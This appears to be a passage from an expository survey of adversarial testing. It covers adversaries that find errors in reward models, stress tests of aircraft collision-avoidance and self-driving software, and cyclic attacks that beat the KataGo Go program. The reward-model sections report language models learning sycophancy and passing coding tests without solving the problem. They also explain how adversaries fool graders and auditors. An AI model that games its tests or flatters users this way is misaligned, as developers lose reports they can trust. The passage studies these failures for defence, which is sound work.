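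Training needed several stabilising measures. Half the steps used to train the grader were correct, and the rest came from current and past versions of the adversary. Removing the entropy bonus lowered average accuracy from 85.2% to 80.9%, and replacing an optimiser designed for two-player games with an ordinary one lowered it to 79.2%. The paper also includes a proof of convergence, which assumes that penalties on each player's own policy are enough to stabilise the game. This assumption can fail when each player's reward depends strongly on what the other does.

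The trained grader still missed some errors, especially when a solution used a theorem without checking that its conditions held. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their adversary had trouble producing such errors, so the grader trained on few of them.

### Using a second grader in place of the truth

Most requests to a chatbot have no known correct answer. Bukharin and colleagues therefore use a second reward model as a stand-in for real quality. Let R₁ be the target grader's score and R₂ the second grader's, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The adversary earns

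- R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T
- R₁ − C otherwise.

T is the average score the target grader gives an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt. C is a constant large enough to make the second case always worse than the first. The weight λ is usually greater than 1.

The table shows why the reward needs both the weight and the threshold. The two graders differ by the same amount on all three answers, and T is 0.

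| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | R₁ − R₂ | R₁ − 10R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both graders approve | 4 | 2 | 2 | −16 |
| B: only the target approves | 1 | −1 | 2 | 11 |
| C: both graders disapprove | −1 | −3 | 2 | 29 |

Rewarding the plain difference would treat the three answers alike, although only B looks like an error by the target grader. The weight of 10 makes A unattractive, but C then has the highest value. The threshold rules out C because the target grader has not approved it.

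An experiment confirmed that the unequal weights and the threshold both matter. A very large reward model stood in for human judgement, and an attack counted as successful if the target rated an answer above average while the large model rated it far below average. The full method succeeded 93% of the time on the training prompts. It succeeded 16% of the time with equal weights and never without the threshold.

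The method also keeps only those adversary's answers for which the target's score exceeds T and the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary answers. Without this filter, the success rate was 73%. Large disagreements are more informative than small ones. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the adversary's answers.

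Bukharin and colleagues used an adversary to attack three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to answers with gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third to answers without punctuation. People and two language models judged whether the adversary's answers were worse than the alternatives.

| Target reward model | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
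|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The middle row shows the risk of using a language model as the standard. Llama 405B confirmed fewer than a third as many attacks as people did, perhaps because it misjudged the same answers. Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of error, since people left about one attack in five unconfirmed for the two Nemotron models.

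### The effect on later training

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial answer with an ordinary answer that that model had scored above average. They labelled the ordinary answer as better without asking anyone to check, then trained a new reward model on the original data plus about 1,000 of these pairs. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

They then trained language models on the repaired graders' scores. A language model trained with a conventional reward model eventually declined in quality as it learned to exploit the grader, while one trained with a repaired reward model stayed above its starting quality for two to three times as many steps. Peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that developers could train for longer before exploitation set in.

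Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, probably because the adversary's answers were not diverse enough. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 needed for conventional training.

### Errors that all the graders share

Disagreement between graders, like disagreement within an ensemble of world models, cannot reveal a shared error, so a repair can look more complete than it is. Suppose the target wrongly approves 100 kinds of bad answer, and the second grader also approves 80 of them. The adversary can earn a high reward only for the other 20. Once retraining has removed those, the attack fails and the target looks robust, although 80 weaknesses remain. The reward even steers the adversary away from those 80. Answer A in the table would still earn −16 if it were a terrible answer that fooled both graders. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge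 this limit.

It also affects how to interpret their finding that attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. The attack on the larger model used the smaller one as the second grader, so the adversary was trained to find answers to which the smaller model gave low scores. The reward therefore partly caused the failure to transfer in that direction, which makes the failure weak evidence of how many errors the models share.

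Reward models are especially likely to share errors when they learn from the same human ratings. If the raters tended to prefer answers that agreed with them, every reward model trained on those ratings could learn to favour flattery. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tried a method that does not depend on disagreement. Their adversary, the Hacker, trains against a second model, the Auditor, which reads the reward model's internal activity and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is

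R + λ log A,

minus a KL penalty. With λ = 1, an answer that the Auditor considers 90% likely to be genuine loses only 0.1, while one it considers 5% likely loses 3.

A good answer can also earn a high reward under this formula, so the researchers need another way to pick out exploits for the Auditor's training. They look for answers that score higher than the one people preferred but differ from the rejected answer in an unusual direction. They measure this direction in the reward model's internal activity and compare it with the step from a rejected answer to a preferred one, which indicates what improvement normally looks like.

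Three measures keep the two models evenly matched. After a warm-up, the Auditor trains only when the Hacker is fooling it. A buffer stores earlier exploits that the Auditor still misses. The Hacker also trains against a slowly changing average of past versions of the Auditor, so that it does not adapt to each small change in the Auditor.

After this contest, the frozen Auditor helps train a new language model. The reward becomes R × A^γ, where a larger γ penalises suspicious answers more heavily. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter model. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and test gaming means passing a coding test without solving the problem.

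| Reward used for training | Sycophancy | Test gaming |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained with the method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

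Beigi and colleagues attribute the weaker results of the disagreement method to biases that the reward models shared, but the table only partly supports this. In the fairest comparison, between the two retrained reward models, the Hacker's answers reduced sycophancy and test gaming each by a little over four percentage points more than the disagreement method did. The rest of the advantage, 6.7 points for sycophancy and 13.9 for test gaming, came from having the Auditor check answers throughout training.

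The Auditor can miss flattery if the human ratings favour it. The direction from rejected to preferred answers will then point towards flattery, and a flattering answer will look like an ordinary improvement. Beigi and colleagues accept that faults in the preference data may need a different remedy.

Resemblance to good examples is another substitute for truth. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge estimates whether an answer came from a set of reference answers or from the language model in training, and both models learn together. This method doesn't need the model's answers to be labelled as correct or incorrect. However, a judge trained to recognise the source of an answer may learn to detect style instead of quality, which is the problem Kirchner and colleagues ran into.

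In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) start with pairs of answers in which people have already chosen one and rejected the other, so they do not need a new judgement for each attack. A search program swaps words or characters in the rejected answer and succeeds if the result outscores the chosen one. In a separate attack, it inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises. The human label remains reliable as long as these edits do not improve the answer. That is a safe assumption for random insertions, but it excludes attacks that write a new answer from scratch.

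Training a reward model against one of these attacks often failed to protect it from the others. Training against several kinds of attack together gave broader protection, and language models trained with the resulting reward model exploited it less. Tamber and colleagues searched for attacks using up to 512 rounds of edits, with 256 candidates in each, and found that smaller searches could make a grader seem much more robust than it was.

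## Tests of finished systems: aircraft collision avoidance and Go programs

Researchers usually attack a grader to retrain it. When they attack a system built for practical use, they often want only to find out how it fails, so they keep the system fixed while they train the adversary.

Airliners carry software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In the 2010s, the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace the existing system, TCAS. In 2015, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing, a method for testing such systems. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method in full and reports the results of using it on prototypes of ACAS X. ACAS X became the accepted standard in September 2018.

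### The simulator and the disturbances

The simulator contains the target and everything around it. In these tests, every aircraft carried the same collision-avoidance software. When the software issued an instruction, the pilot obeyed after five seconds, or after three if the instruction changed an earlier one.

The adversary controls the *disturbances*, the random parts of the simulation, which here were the pilots' choices of speed, turn and climb. Once a pilot began to obey an instruction, the adversary could still vary the speed and the turn but not the climb.

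The prototype was a compiled program that did not expose its internal state, so the adversary could not save a flight halfway through and return to it. For each second of flight, the adversary chose a seed, a number that determines the output of the simulator's random-number generator. It did not set the pilots' commands directly. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the adversary could replay a promising opening and try a different continuation. It chose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and explores the branches that have earned the most reward, while still trying less-explored ones.

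### A reward for likely failures

The adversary earns

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far it was from failure
- log p(x | s) at every earlier step, where p(x | s) is the probability of disturbance x in situation s.

The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so the last term rewards the adversary for making the whole sequence of disturbances likely. Lee and colleagues include it because an adversary can almost always force a failure, for example by making an oncoming driver swerve into a car's path too late for any system to react. The term keeps the adversary near ordinary behaviour, much as the KL penalty did in Minecraft.

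For ACAS X, a failure was a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The distance d was how far apart the aircraft were at their closest approach. Suppose R_E is 100 and d is in feet.

| Encounter | Reward at the end | Sum of log-probabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary turns; the aircraft pass 400 feet apart horizontally and 80 feet vertically | 100 | −20 | 80 |
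| Violent dives; the aircraft collide | 100 | −70 | 30 |
| Ordinary flight; the aircraft miss by 1,000 feet | −1,000 | −12 | −1,012 |

The adversarial agent receives a higher reward for a plausible near-collision than for an improbable collision. Both count as failures, and the reward depends on how likely a failure is but not on how severe it is.

The ranking depends on the size of the bonus and the units of distance. If d were in miles and R_E were 0, the miss would earn about −12.2 and the near-collision −20, so the adversary would do better by avoiding failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) gives a version for aircraft that has no distance term and applies an infinite penalty to any run without a failure. Every failure then outranks every miss, but the adversary can't tell from the reward which misses came close to failure.

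### What the searches found in ACAS X

Lee and colleagues ran 100 searches with two aircraft, starting each search from a different position likely to lead to a conflict. They found near-collisions in 18 of these searches and in 25 of another 100 searches with three aircraft. Random simulation found none when given the same computing time as the two-aircraft searches.

Many of the two-aircraft failures depended on timing. In one, the software instructed the upper aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before its pilot responded. That aircraft, now the lower one, climbed towards the other, and the software reversed the instruction too late to separate them.

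Other failures occurred only when a pilot manoeuvred hard against an instruction before obeying it, or accelerated suddenly towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. ACAS X could intervene earlier in such cases, but would then issue more unnecessary alerts.

The three-aircraft searches exposed a fault in how the aircraft coordinate. Pairs of aircraft exchange messages to settle which will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level while they move around it. In some of the failures, all three received conflicting messages, followed the same instruction and closed in on each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew of this problem, and the teams for both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it.

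The likelihood term is only as accurate as the model of ordinary flying it relies on. Lee and colleagues describe one failure, with a fast turn and a steep descent, as very unlikely in real operation, but their model gave it a probability density about 12 times that of the failure during the pilot's delay. The simulator also left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so it overstated how often pilots would make sudden manoeuvres.

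### Failures that a baseline avoids

When a new system replaces an old one, developers want to know whether it fails anywhere that the old one did not. Lee and colleagues' differential version runs two simulators in parallel, one with the tested system and one with the baseline, and feeds both the same seeds. If dₜ and d_b are the closest approaches in the two simulators, the reward at the end is

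(R_E if the tested system fails, otherwise −dₜ) − (R_E if the baseline fails, otherwise −d_b).

The adversary's reward also includes the log-probabilities of the disturbances in both simulators. The reward resembles regret, except that it uses the baseline's result instead of the best possible one.

This formula also rewards the adversary for driving the baseline's aircraft further apart. If the aircraft miss each other by 500 feet under the tested system and by 5,000 under the baseline, the adversary receives 4,500 without finding a failure. It receives R_E + 1,000 for a failure that the baseline avoids by 1,000 feet, so the bonus R_E has to exceed 3,500 for the failure to score higher.

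Lee and colleagues tested ACAS X with TCAS as the baseline, searching from 2,700 starting positions and keeping the ten best runs from each. They found 28 near-collisions from 10 starting positions. When they reversed the roles, they found 39 from 22 positions. The number of positions is the better comparison, because runs from the same position may be near-copies. Both counts favour ACAS X. Ordinary simulations of up to 75 million encounters also favoured ACAS X, in which it reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%.

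In several of the cases where only ACAS X failed, TCAS had issued its instructions earlier. ACAS X waits longer to avoid unnecessary alerts, which leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. But once the two systems give different instructions, the same seed can produce different pilot behaviour in each simulator, so TCAS may have succeeded because it faced an easier situation.

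### Crashes that the car did not cause

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to self-driving cars and called for a tighter definition of the failures worth finding. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) showed the need for one in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. Their adversary controlled pedestrians at a crossing and the noise in a car's sensors. In all 25 failures it found with the ordinary reward in a test with two cars and two pedestrians, the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian walked up to it.

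The ordinary reward in these tests was

- 0 for a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) for a run that ended without one
- −M at every earlier step, where M measures how far the disturbance was from its average, in units similar to standard deviations.

M stands in for the log-probability, but it penalizes a single large disturbance too little. Suppose that each disturbance is a single number that follows a bell curve. One disturbance of four standard deviations, followed by three average ones, gives the adversary a total penalty of 4, and so do four disturbances of one standard deviation each. Yet the second sequence is about 400 times as likely, because the logarithm of a bell curve falls with the square of the distance from the mean.

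Corso and colleagues tried two changes. One was to count a collision only if the car had broken a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. These rules set a minimum safe distance based on speeds, reaction times and braking limits, and specify how each party must respond when the distance becomes unsafe. The adversary then received a reward of 0 only if the car had responded improperly for more than a set fraction of the run. Otherwise, the penalty depended on the fraction of the run in which the car had responded improperly, instead of on its distance to the pedestrian.

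In runs with one car and one pedestrian, most collisions under the ordinary reward were not the car's fault. Under the new reward, the car had broken the rules in every collision, usually for over a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise caused the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it.

Blame under such rules differs from regret, because a car might break a rule in a crash that no driver could have avoided, or obey every rule and still miss an easy chance to swerve. The result depends on the assumed reaction time and braking limits, which Corso and colleagues say developers should choose with care.

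Their other change replaced the reward of 0 for a collision with a bonus for differing from collisions found earlier. To measure the difference, they divided each path into the same number of segments and averaged the distances between matching segments.

| Failure | Ordinary reward | Reward for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moved too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car drove too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
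| One car drove too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

Adding only the reward for variety turned up failures that the car could have prevented, but the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes for later work.

The distance term is also optional. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) reports that the term speeds up learning by bringing pedestrians closer to the car in early runs. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020) omits it in its harder scenarios because a tester may not always have a useful measure of closeness.

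### An adversary that beats a champion and loses to amateurs

A likelihood term makes sense when nobody is trying to cause the failure. But in a competitive game, an opponent who knows of a weakness can exploit it every time, even if it rarely comes up in ordinary play.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and can capture each other's stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They rewarded the adversaries for winning, regardless of the margin. The adversaries could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see its parameters.

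A player could beat KataGo by being better at Go, which would not expose a particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to ordinary human players, even though KataGo beats strong human players.

The adversary started with random parameters and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, leaving it with little to learn from. It therefore trained against progressively stronger targets, moving on each time its win rate passed a threshold. The targets ran from an early version of KataGo's network to the latest one. The researchers then increased the number of positions KataGo examined before each move, known as *visits*.

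In *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues (2021) tried other rewards against a much weaker target in the board game Breakthrough. An adversary trained on wins and losses won almost no games. One rewarded for making the target less certain about which move to choose made games longer but didn't win either. A third, rewarded for lowering the target's estimate of its chances of winning, won about 40% of games. That reward would have given little guidance against KataGo, whose estimate stayed high until it was about to lose.

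### Two ways to beat KataGo

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules, then passed too, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

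Another adversary, trained against the protected version, found a deeper fault. It lured KataGo into forming a ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. This *cyclic attack* also worked when KataGo used search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None, with the passing defence | 100% |
| 4,096, with the passing defence | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
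| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

KataGo is already far stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and 10 million visits can take over an hour per move. The last two rows come from only 50 games each. Training this adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

For most of each lost game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%. Its estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary's own predictions changed more slowly and were less confident. The adversary's reward did not depend on KataGo's predictions, but it still found the kind of confident error that Beat the Machine paid people to look for.

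An expert Go player on the team learned the attack from the game records. Without a computer's help, he beat a top-ranked KataGo program in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other players have used the attack against several other Go programs. KataGo had been widely used since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

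### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developer began training it on cyclic positions in December 2022, starting 0.08% of its practice games from them. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version using only 32 visits. But after further training against the new versions, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence, along with two other defences. One alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a transformer.

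| Target | New adversary's win rate | Target's visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | 81% | 512 |
| After nine rounds | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary that beat the nine-round target 81% of the time at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same team, reports that another adversary's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536.

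All but one of these adversaries used cyclic attacks. The exception, in the first row, got KataGo to give up two stones for nothing, then used a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer suggested that the network fails to account for this rule because it almost never changes the result.

The developer also explained why fixing one cyclic attack leaves so many others. The rings can differ in size, in what they enclose and in how many free points surround them, and there are too many combinations to cover with examples. Such positions seldom arise when KataGo plays itself. An adversary that has found one or two of them has little incentive to look for more, so each round of training repairs only a small part of the weakness. In the nine rounds run by Tseng and colleagues, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute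 as training KataGo to resist them.

The same pattern appeared in a neural network that detects errors in a quantum computer. In *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), retraining the network cut an adversary's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. Successful attacks at the original weak point fell by 96%, but a newly trained adversary found another weak point. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, a faster alternative that doesn't train an adversary and instead searches for a varied set of situations that defeat a game-playing agent.

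KataGo switched its main training run to transformers in August 2026. Its announcements describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient, but that is not evidence that they resist adversaries. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was a different, weaker network, but its losses to adversaries are a good reason to test the new ones.

Losing to a strong player is different from losing to an adversarial attack. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. He had a two-stone head start and apparently won by playing well, without using a cyclic attack.

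### From a failure to a failure rate

One reproducible failure proves that the target can fail, at least in the simulator, but a search that finds nothing proves much less. In 82 of the two-aircraft searches, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the adversary had missed one. Three of the intermediate targets in the nine-round Go defence looked robust because the adversaries trained against them did poorly, but the final adversary beat all three.

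The 18% for ACAS X is the share of chosen starting positions from which an intensive search found a failure, not the failure rate for ordinary flights.

A tester can estimate the rate in ordinary use by *importance sampling*, the weighting that Uesato and colleagues used for their simulated humanoid. Let p(x) be the probability of a run x in ordinary use, q(x) the probability that the tester draws it, and F(x) 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

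failure rate = Σ p(x)F(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · F(x),

so the tester can draw runs from q, multiply each failure by p(x)/q(x) and take the average over all runs.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in one run in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian 20% of the time when this happens. The true rate is 2 crashes per 100,000 runs. A tester who makes the pedestrian step out in half of 1,000 runs will see about 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, which is also 2 per 100,000. Random testing would need about 50,000 runs to produce one crash.

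The method fails badly if the tester rarely samples another cause of crashes. Suppose low sun blinds the car's camera in one run in 1,000 and always causes a crash, but the tester draws such runs only once in 100,000. A set of 1,000 runs will probably contain none, and the estimate will miss most of the risk. If one does appear, its weight of 100 adds 0.1 to the estimate, when the correct contribution is 0.001.

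The ideal tester would draw only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in ordinary use. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single run would measure it. Building this tester requires already knowing the failure rate, but a real tester can approximate it. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that estimating the whole distribution of failures also reveals individual failures and the most likely one. An adversary trained by adaptive stress testing approximates the ideal tester poorly because it may never draw some failures. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that methods for finding failures tend to converge on a single one, such as the most likely or the most severe.
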